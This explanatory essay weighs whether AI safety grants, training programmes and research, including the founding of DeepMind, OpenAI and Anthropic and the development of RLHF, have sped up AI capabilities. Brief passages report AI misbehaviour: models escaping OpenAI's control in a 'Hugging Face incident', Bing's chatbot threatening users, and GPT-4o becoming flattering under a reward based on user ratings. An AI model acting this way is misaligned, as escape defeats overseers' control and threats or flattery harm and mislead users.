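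MATS has since become much harder to get into, accepting 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. Its defenders say that participants' technical ability has risen consistently. A critic who has watched several cohorts says that many recent participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival, and that the programme increasingly selects for the machine-learning skills that labs pay for. Someone who attended both an early cohort and a recent one found that most people in the recent one were very concerned about the danger, though a few had hardly thought about it. If concern about AI risk makes people less likely to leave for capabilities work, selecting on coding tests alone could raise both the average quality of research and the number of people who leave.

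If a lab hires a MATS alumnus for a product team, the effect is reduced because the lab would probably otherwise have hired somebody else, perhaps slightly less able. Similarly, Coefficient Giving's field-building staff expect training programmes to speed up the AI industry as a whole much less than they may have in the past, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from outside the safety community.

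The same reasoning applies to safety jobs. If 50 trained people compete for 20 posts, training another ten gives employers a better choice of candidates but creates no new posts. Training adds most when employers have money to hire but can't find suitable people. Kidd pointed out that alumni can also create jobs themselves, and three had started teams or organisations by 2023. MATS now says about 10 per cent of alumni have co-founded safety start-ups.

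Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed out, as studies of medical research grants have done, would show how much difference a place makes. MATS now rejects more than nine in ten applicants, so a comparison group exists. Clay says several fellowship leaders want such an estimate.

### A few people may matter most

Estimates of the break-even ratio compare typical researchers, but a few people can contribute far more. Suppose one of the 10 alumni in capabilities contributes as much as 1,000 ordinary researchers, so the ten together count as 1,009. At a ratio of 10, 80 ordinary safety researchers can offset only 800 ordinary capabilities researchers, and the programme does more harm than good. At a ratio of 100, they can offset 8,000, and the programme is worthwhile again.

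One of the 80 safety researchers may also be exceptional. If talent were spread evenly, an outstanding person would be eight times as likely to be in this group as among those in capabilities. But talent may not be spread evenly, since labs can pay far more for the best people. Founders are the clearest examples on both sides. Hobbhahn started a safety organisation that now employs others, while the founders of some frontier labs also had links to the safety community.

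In 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a Coefficient Giving grantee, to start a capabilities company called Mechanize. The company builds simulated work tasks that AI developers can use to train their models. Its stated goal is to automate the whole economy.

Mechanize's founders argue that full automation would bring enormous economic growth and will come whether or not any particular company pursues it. On that view, speeding it up is a benefit, and Epoch AI's donors have no reason to regret supporting them. Critics in the safety field think donors who wanted to make AI safer helped pay for the expertise and reputation behind a company that makes AI more powerful. One critic listed Mechanize right after Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among the companies that founders from the safety field had built.

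The disagreement is partly about whether faster AI progress is harmful, which career data can't settle. How much the grants contributed is also unclear. The three founders could have joined an AI company without ever working at Epoch AI, and other companies sell similar training tasks. But years of paid work studying AI progress at the nonprofit probably helped them choose a product and persuade investors. Coefficient Giving evidently doesn't see the episode as a reason to stop funding Epoch AI, since its latest renewal is more than double what it gave over the previous four years.

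People also disagree about how common such cases are. A defender of new safety organisations knew of only two companies from the safety field that sold training tasks, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. A critic replied that selling training tasks had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two. Counting organisations has the same weakness as counting people, because one successful company could have more effect than all 150 safety organisations.

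This uncertainty has made some funders cautious about growth. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement because it would dilute the field's quality, and grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. Frontier AI companies still grew two- to threefold a year, the post notes. Keeping 80 people out of safety work may matter a lot, while keeping ten out of capabilities work makes little difference when that field is expanding so fast.

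### Should safety researchers work at frontier labs?

Critics of lab safety jobs worry that some safety researchers will switch to capabilities teams, and also that those who stay will help the lab grow faster, even if they do no capabilities work themselves. A respected safety team can help a lab hire engineers who have doubts about AI, and it can reassure customers and politicians.

Suppose a lab has 50 safety researchers and 5,000 people working on capabilities. At a break-even ratio of 10, the safety researchers can offset 500 capabilities researchers. If the lab could not have hired 500 of its capabilities staff, or 10 per cent, without the safety team, the benefit disappears. The harm would be smaller if most of those recruits would otherwise have worked for a rival lab. Nobody seems to have measured how much a safety team helps a lab to recruit, though a survey of people who accepted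 and declined a lab's job offers could give some idea.

Counting lab safety staff as capabilities researchers would not by itself make the training programmes look harmful. If 25 of the 80 alumni in safety worked at labs and were counted this way, the split would be 55 in safety to 35 in capabilities. If one safety researcher offsets 10 capabilities researchers, those 55 could still offset 550. The programmes would be harmful on balance only if the ratio were far lower than people at MATS think, or if each safety researcher at a lab brought in many capabilities staff.

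One critic argues that field-building programmes do harm when they move people into jobs that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and do good when they help people understand the situation and explain it accurately. The critic also argues that lab employees face pressure to understate the risks, and that Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's models at the time of the debate. If that comparison is right, years of work by Anthropic's safety staff had achieved very little.

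A defender of the training programmes replied that Anthropic's safety work has some value and that more people should be doing safety work at both companies. Lab staff can study models before release and influence how the company tests them. Before the Hugging Face incident, for example, only people inside OpenAI could have fixed the test environment. But the models got out even though OpenAI had safety researchers, so having them inside a lab does not always prevent such incidents.

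In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. Whether a departure reduces risk depends on who fills the job and what the person who left does next. If the lab hires an equally careful replacement, it loses little, and the leaver can do other safety work. If it hires someone less willing to object to a dangerous plan, or nobody at all, the leaver's work elsewhere has to make up for the loss. When many people leave together, good replacements are harder to find, but the departures may do more to alarm the public and hurt the lab's recruitment.

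Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* gives some of these people another option by funding them to start safety organisations. Coefficient Giving is making a public call for founders, setting up a network of talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals, approaching candidates directly, and holding pitch days and workshops with other groups. It wants AI to have something like aviation's accident investigators or finance's independent auditors.

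Project Tailwind asks for people who care more about solving big problems than about making big profits. That should help avoid another Mechanize, although applicants may claim this motive because they know the funder wants it. One commentator who wants more people to found organisations still expects that encouraging young people to start something in AI safety will usually produce a company that sells training tasks to labs. A nonprofit with long-term funding is under less pressure to sell to labs than a start-up that has to find customers, and someone who has already given up a lab salary has shown some commitment.

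The project launched in September 2026, so it is too early to judge its results. A founder who hires 20 people will affect the size of the field mostly through those hires. The field barely grows if they come from other safety groups. It grows more if they are trained people without safety jobs, like the three MATS scholars who were still looking for work in December 2024, because the grants that paid for their training then lead to safety work.

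## Did safety donors and their networks speed up the founding of AI labs?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had early help from people who worried about the dangers of AI. If the labs would otherwise have started years later or never, that help may have done more harm than many later safety grants did good. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI a grant. Other backers bought shares in DeepMind and Anthropic, and some people only made introductions or spread ideas. Of these kinds of help, the grant probably mattered least to whether the labs were founded.

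### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, when few investors took the idea seriously. That summer, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the Singularity Institute. The institute was a small nonprofit working on the risks of superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded it, and its donors included Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal.

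The New York Times reported in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Hassabis, one of the two, had spent a year preparing for the meeting. Thiel met them again the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, which according to Business Insider was DeepMind's first significant investment.

The Singularity Institute's donors helped pay for the event that brought DeepMind's founders to San Francisco. This was a spillover, but its size is hard to estimate. The founders had spent a year preparing to meet one investor and would probably have found another way to reach him, but perhaps not as quickly.

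Jaan Tallinn's investment fund bought shares in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Tallinn has corrected descriptions of him as an original funder, since the fund took no part in the first round. Elon Musk also invested, and has said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. Neither of them determined whether DeepMind was founded.

### OpenAI's founding

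In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Tallinn, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI risk. Musk attended, and soon afterwards pledged $10 million for grants to safety researchers. He had warned in 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. By his own account, he had also argued with Google co-founder Larry Page about the danger and had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, which it did in early 2014.

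Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit. Musk and other entrepreneurs pledged $1 billion, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. Its founders included Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised to develop artificial general intelligence safely and to share its work openly.

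Fear of AI and distrust of Google were both causes of OpenAI's founding. Musk already feared AI before the Puerto Rico conference, though the conference may have strengthened his fear. Anyone who blames the conference for OpenAI should also give it some credit for the $10 million in safety research grants it led to.

OpenAI never received most of the $1 billion it was promised. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts it at about $44 million between 2015 and 2017. OpenAI has said it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from all other donors. The 2026 trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its early donors, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

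### A grant with a board seat

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced its grant to OpenAI in March of that year, 15 months after the lab's launch, so the grant can't have caused OpenAI's founding. The grant was $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money it gave. It thought the few companies explicitly trying to build transformative AI would be essential to technical safety research, and would affect how seriously people took the risks and how governments responded. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Open Philanthropy's forecast that OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk, if transformative AI came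 within 20 years, has held up well.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy had at first disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, since some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreements, though it expected new ones.

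The two organisations also had close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best partners largely on its technical advisers' opinions, but did not say which advisers. Trust between friends may have made the partnership possible, but it also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI independently.

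In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not discuss the risk that its money would speed up AI and leave less time to prepare, which was a large omission. It did note that most of OpenAI's work advanced the state of the art, and it expected general support for the lab to be beneficial even without the partnership.

Karnofsky addressed that risk in a later interview. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but said that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. He thought the company that would have existed in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. He did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

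### Whether the money made OpenAI faster

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later reread messages from around 2016 and talked to Karnofsky about what would have happened without it. Moskovitz puts the probability that OpenAI would not have started up at "effectively 0%". He thinks OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have held its next fundraising and created its for-profit company before 2019. Alternatively, OpenAI's first donors might have given more.

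Moskovitz even hopes that the grant slowed AI progress, which it could have done by delaying investment from Microsoft. Creating a for-profit company allowed OpenAI to take $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, several times what all its donors had given. If the $30 million grant kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for six months longer, it may also have delayed Microsoft's investment by six months.

Critics find it odd that OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could have raised the same money elsewhere on equally good terms. A worse deal elsewhere might have slowed OpenAI down. Moskovitz replies that young companies routinely give seats to their major backers. He recalls Altman's invitation as friendly, with no pressure to accept.

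Another critic argued that money buys attempts at a breakthrough, and that nobody can predict which attempt will succeed. The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract much larger investors. A lab that can afford *n* draws has a chance of at least one success of

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

An extra $30 million buys 30 more draws, and their value depends on how many the lab could already afford.

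| Other money available ($ million) | Chance of a breakthrough without the grant | Chance with the grant | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26.0% | 26.0 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 96.4% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

Moskovitz points out that OpenAI's first backers had promised up to $1 billion, which would make the grant's effect negligible. But OpenAI's figures suggest that donors gave it around $135 million in total. If that includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million, and OpenAI could not have drawn on more of the promised money, it would have had about $100 million without the grant, and the gain would be close to 10 percentage points.

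Moskovitz calls the urn a bad analogy. He saw many rounds of funding as a board member of Vicarious, an AI company that was purely a research lab for most of its life. To raise those rounds, the company needed somebody to get excited about the story, plus small milestones along the way. OpenAI would also have needed to replace only $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going, which takes a much less impressive result than raising $1 billion.

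This seems to describe how labs raise money better than the urn does. OpenAI had famous founders and could probably have replaced the grant. But fundraising takes time, and investors might have demanded something in return, so the grant could still have sped up OpenAI's progress by weeks or months.

A short delay matters if early progress at OpenAI set off a race. If all $30 million of the grant went to capabilities work and displaced no other money, $3 million of extra safety work would offset it at a break-even ratio of 10. A critic of the grant would say that $30 million spent at OpenAI in 2017 sped up AI far more than $30 million of ordinary capabilities spending does today, so the ordinary ratio doesn't apply.

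People who have debated the grant disagree about how much of a speed-up in the race would be acceptable in exchange for a greater focus on safety. One defender thought that making OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment would be well worth making the race 0.001 per cent faster, but believed the true speed-up was much larger. A critic thought a 0.1 per cent speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but was unsure enough to change sides in response to a decent argument.

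The same defender thought that people mattered far more than money, and estimated that the safety-motivated people who worked at OpenAI may together have brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The grant may have encouraged some of them to join by making OpenAI look like a respectable employer, but most would probably have worked there anyway. The estimate is a guess, though it came from someone who considered the grant one of Open Philanthropy's best.

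### What the board seat achieved

Moskovitz says that Karnofsky used the board seat to raise safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He adds that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes, and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. Someone else remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes which a confidentiality agreement kept secret, so outsiders can't check the claim.

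Open Philanthropy planned to check whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did, and to review it more thoroughly after three years, but it does not seem to have published that review. While Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI adopted a charter promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence. It also put its new for-profit company under the nonprofit board's control. Karnofsky may have helped bring about both changes, but others at OpenAI wanted them too.

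One commentator became convinced that the grant was worthwhile when OpenAI pledged computing power for alignment in 2023. The alignment team reportedly never received what OpenAI had promised.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that September. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, the charity movement that provided much of AI safety's early funding. Gizmodo notes that Toner had written for the movement's website and that McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures, which funds the Centre for Effective Altruism. OpenAI nevertheless said that none of its directors were effective altruists.

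On 17 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley then left the board.

It is not clear that the board removed Altman over safety. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. Emails, diary entries and text messages became public in Musk's lawsuit, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the trial revealed more about the removal.

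The day after the board removed Altman, someone who still thought the grant was a good bet worried that he might start a new lab that cared less about safety, or return and get rid of the safety-focused directors. The second fear largely came true. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they needed his staff and his main investor to accept the decision. A board seat may therefore give a donor little influence over a lab once the lab depends on much larger sums from other people.

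### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. They wanted to study safety on the most capable models, which meant building such models themselves. In May 2021 they announced a $124 million funding round led by Tallinn. Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. The center, a Swiss nonprofit, is now called Macroscopic, according to Manifund.

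In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million. About $500 million of it came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders also backed the Future Fund.

All this money bought shares, so totals of safety philanthropy don't include it. But most of it came from people who also gave to AI safety. Safety donors did more to finance Anthropic than to finance any other new lab.

Anthropic's founders could have raised some money without safety donors and their networks, because they included people who had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time. But ordinary investors were more cautious in 2021 than they later became. Cohere, a language-model company started by former Google researchers, raised $40 million that year, about a third of what Anthropic had raised in its first round four months earlier. By late 2022 investors were less cautious, and Google put roughly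 $300 million into Anthropic.

FTX's money arrived about eight months before Google's. If Google would have been just as willing to invest in a smaller Anthropic, eight months is a rough estimate of how much FTX's investment sped the company up. Without any of the safety donors, Anthropic might have been a year or more behind. It might also have accepted an investor less interested in safety, or its founders might have joined a larger company.

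If safety donors helped Anthropic start sooner, that did not necessarily make the race between AI labs start sooner. Anthropic has said that it had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back because a release might set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But Anthropic has since become one of the main competitors, and each strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Its founders argue that a careful lab at the frontier can also push the others to adopt better safety practices.

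Anthropic still has close links with the network that helped fund it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky, now married to Daniela Amodei, works at Anthropic and led the development of its latest safety policy. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

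### Who else would have built such labs?

Large technology companies were already investing in AI for commercial reasons, and their work did not depend on safety donors. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid against each other and DeepMind for a three-person company founded by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Google won with $44 million. Facebook opened its own AI laboratory a year later. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design OpenAI used for its GPT models.

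OpenAI's main contribution was to make these models much larger and then release one to the public. Google had an impressive chatbot by 2021 but did not release it. Without OpenAI, Google or someone else would probably have released one eventually, but rivals and investors might have taken longer to see how much money there was to make. A delay of one or two years seems more plausible than five, though this is a judgement based on a single history.

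Labs also compete for the same investors and staff. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a small open model would help to discourage similar releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to an email reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. If a leading lab can hold back newcomers, there would be more of them without it. Counting only the lab's own discoveries would therefore overstate how much it sped up the field.

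Musk would have been an obvious person to found an AI lab even if OpenAI had not existed. He feared Google, had the money, and later started xAI, in 2023. But his fear came partly from the safety movement's ideas, so estimating the movement's influence means asking what he and Altman would have done if nobody had persuaded them that AI was both near and dangerous.

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when almost nobody took its goal seriously, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

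As a founder of OpenAI, Altman is a good witness to why it started, but a weaker one on DeepMind. He also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, one of his harshest critics. Safety donors and their networks could have helped cause the foundings without making them happen much earlier. Hassabis and Legg had wanted to build general intelligence for years before they met Thiel, and Sutskever was already a leading researcher at Google.

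Some people in AI safety agree with Altman and think Yudkowsky made the situation much worse by his own standards. Others would rather have DeepMind and OpenAI in the lead than a financial firm or a company like Google, Microsoft or Facebook that has no particular concern about the risks. Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft became OpenAI's biggest outside backer, which weakens that argument, but it still has some force because the founders brought their concern about safety with them.

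The number of labs may matter as much as their character. Many people who worried about AI in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race. When Musk and Altman started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, they reduced the risk that one company would control the technology, but they also gave Google a competitor. Someone who fears a monopoly more than a race could count OpenAI's founding as a benefit.

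### Counting the labs without counting the movement

In a debate about training and recruitment for AI safety, one critic argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of this work, it has probably done far more harm than good. A member of Coefficient Giving's field-building team replied that anyone who counts those labs must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk as a result. The team member argued that without that movement, AI would have come somewhat later, but people would have faced it more blindly and with less time to prepare usefully.

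Another participant thought it plausible that the harm was larger, but agreed that the benefits should be counted as broadly as the harms. These benefits include a long public record of warning about the danger for altruistic reasons, which matters now that governments and the public are looking for people to trust.

Some made-up dates show how this argument works. Suppose the time people have to prepare runs from when serious safety work starts to when dangerous AI arrives.

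| History | Serious safety work starts | Dangerous AI arrives | Years to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety movement that also helps labs | 2015 | 2030 | 15 |
| No safety movement | 2025 | 2033 | 8 |
| Safety movement that refuses to help labs | 2015 | 2032 | 17 |

In this example, the movement brought dangerous AI forward by three years and safety work forward by ten, so people have seven more years to prepare. The critic's argument would hold if the labs had brought AI forward by more than ten years, or if companies and governments would have begun serious safety work soon after 2015 anyway.

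The third row is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to invest in a lab. Donors could have paid for safety research in 2021 without buying shares in Anthropic, so the investment has to be justified by its own benefits alone, such as safety research at Anthropic or influence over the company's decisions. The same applies to the $30 million for OpenAI. A book about the dangers of AI is different, because its author can't stop an ambitious reader from concluding that AI is worth building.

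The years in the table also differ in value. Some safety research needs capable models to study, so a year of work in 2029 may be worth several in 2016. If so, making dangerous AI arrive sooner does more harm than a simple count of years suggests when it leaves researchers less time to work with capable models before they become dangerous.

Even if the movement did harm early on by helping to start a race between AI labs, that doesn't make the next safety grant harmful, because the race is already under way.

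### Donors' shares in AI companies today

Coefficient Giving still expects to invest in AI companies, though grants will remain its main method of funding. Some of the most important safety and biosecurity work happens at for-profit companies, and an investment can support it on a larger scale while returning some of the value to charity. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving expects to make several such investments over the coming years, totalling hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

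Since October 2026, Coefficient Giving's default has been to give the shares from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the transfer will be immediate, but the charity does not expect cash from the shares for some time.

Giving the shares away removes a conflict of interest but does not reduce the spillover, since the company can spend the money the same way whoever owns the shares. The policy applies only to future investments, so it would not have covered Moskovitz's 2021 investment in Anthropic.

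Whether an investment speeds up AI depends on what other investors would have done. Suppose a donor invests $50 million in a company, and ordinary investors would otherwise have supplied 90 per cent of it. The company gains only $5 million, but the donor still gets all the shares that $50 million buys. If the donor later spends any profit on safety work, displacing those investors has made the investment better. If ordinary investors would have supplied nothing, the company gains the full $50 million. This does the most good when the company's product makes AI safer, and the most harm when the company speeds up the AI race.

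Funding practices vary. The funder Macroscopic also makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest. METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, and told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI labs. Such rules will matter more if Anthropic's founders give away 80 per cent of their shares, as Pollard says they have promised to do.

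Safety funding is also less stable when donors own shares in AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of wealth tied to AI. If the companies' value collapsed, the field's two best-known individual donors could have less to give just as donations from AI company staff dried up. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled. But share prices can also fall while the technology keeps improving, for instance if competition forces companies to charge less.

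## Does safety research itself speed up AI development?

A donor who gives nothing to AI companies can still speed them up, because anyone can use published safety research. A method that makes a model safer may also make it a better product. Developers may learn how models work from a study of why they fail, which helps in building stronger ones. And if a model seems less dangerous, its developer may release it sooner or train a bigger one.

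This last effect can occur even when the research doesn't improve capabilities. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. If better methods had cut that to three months, GPT-4 could have come out up to three months earlier. Better monitoring tools might also have shortened OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face break-in. A shorter pause could still be good if the tools worked.

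### Training on human feedback

The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually called RLHF. A language model fresh from its main training can only continue a piece of text. Given a question, it may add five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF teaches it to answer:

1. People write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them.
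2. The model writes several answers to each of many new questions, and people pick the ones they prefer.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
4. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the first model from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

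The reward model usually puts the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B at

*1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Once the model predicts well, it can rate millions of answers that nobody has time to read.

Safety researchers wanted a way to train AI from human judgements because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define in code. In the first big project, in 2017, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing about 900 pairs of short video clips.

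OpenAI relied on donations at the time, so its donors paid for much of the early work. One of them, Open Philanthropy, gave $30 million to OpenAI in general, not to this project. Google also paid for some of the early work, because three of the first paper's six authors worked at DeepMind. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, started a team at OpenAI to apply the method to language models. Paul Christiano took over when Irving left and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team then began using it in OpenAI's products, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

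### Christiano's defence and the replies

Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano defended work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't productively study the harder problems until somebody has built the basic solution and seen where it fails. More ambitious methods also need the same parts as RLHF. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, whose verdicts serve as the feedback.

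Christiano also thought that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought it unwise to try to slow AI down by keeping it unhelpful, like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and people turn against them. Doing so might also only delay progress, which would then come faster and more abruptly.

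In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that this work and early language-model training at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent from 2017 to 2020, or "a few days".

One critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up its own version.

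Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, which he said they would have done by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also argued that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, so his team was poor evidence of what people without that motive would have done.

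The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than they first appeared. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have had an effect of this size, and thought that a one-year increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by less than a week. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. The critic thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building general intelligence.

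In dollars, though, the critic's figure is hard to offset. At a break-even ratio of 10, offsetting $10 billion of capabilities work takes $1 billion of safety work, and OpenAI's donors had given only about $135 million in total. At a ratio of 100, it takes $100 million.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious in February 2023 for threatening its users. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic took its bad behaviour as a sign that a chatbot needed RLHF to be commercially viable. But the claim about its training was only a guess, and other mistakes by Microsoft could have caused the behaviour.

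Another objection was that Christiano's work had achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. The timing of the harm matters too. If the work brought RLHF forward by a year, it gave researchers an extra year to study its failures but also let companies start selling better chatbots a year earlier.

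### What happened next

Later events support Christiano's view that others would have found a way. Other developers soon adopted RLHF, and in May 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Because at least one good alternative appeared so soon, OpenAI's early work probably didn't bring useful chatbots forward by many years.

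But the claim that RLHF mattered little to companies now looks wrong. Training on people's preferences became a standard step in making a chatbot. Reinforcement learning also became one of the main ways to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers without human ratings. DeepSeek's R1 model made this approach famous in January 2025. Irving's team had built some of the early tools for training language models with reinforcement learning, though nobody seems to have measured how much later work relied on them.

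The safety benefits were real but incomplete. RLHF rewards answers that people like, including flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering, and blamed this partly on a new reward based on users' ratings. Researchers could study this failure in a working product, as Christiano had hoped, but the product had so many users that the failure could also do harm.

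A speed-up of a few days to a few months seems most plausible. That would be large for one research project, but smaller than the six months to three years that one defender of Open Philanthropy's grant attributed to all the safety-motivated people at OpenAI.

### What developers learn from looking inside

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, rarely improves a product directly, but it can show developers what makes a model work well. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, they help the model write "Lovelace" the next time it reaches "Ada".

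Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used this finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to test a rival kind of language model that can process long texts with less computation. It did badly at this sort of copying, so they redesigned it, and the new version came close to matching the standard design on ordinary text. Safety donors had supplied much of Anthropic's early funding, so this is a fairly direct path from their money to a capabilities result. But the team also found a similar weakness with an older memory test, so it might have made the same improvement without Anthropic's work.

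Building misbehaving models in order to study them may have similar effects. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that the most realistic examples of a dangerous system would share the abilities that make future systems powerful, so building such examples would advance capabilities.

Christiano expected such accidental contributions to be a small part of AI progress, because few people work on safety and they aren't trying to speed anything up. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 600 technical safety researchers, and each safety researcher contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. Together the safety researchers contribute as much as 60 extra capabilities researchers would, which speeds up progress by 0.6 per cent, or about two days a year. On these numbers, their work is worthwhile if the break-even ratio is above 0.1. As with trainees,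 however, one exceptional result could matter more than the average.

### FrontierMath

A benchmark, or standard test, shows developers where their models are weak and gives them a score to improve. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until December, when OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models.

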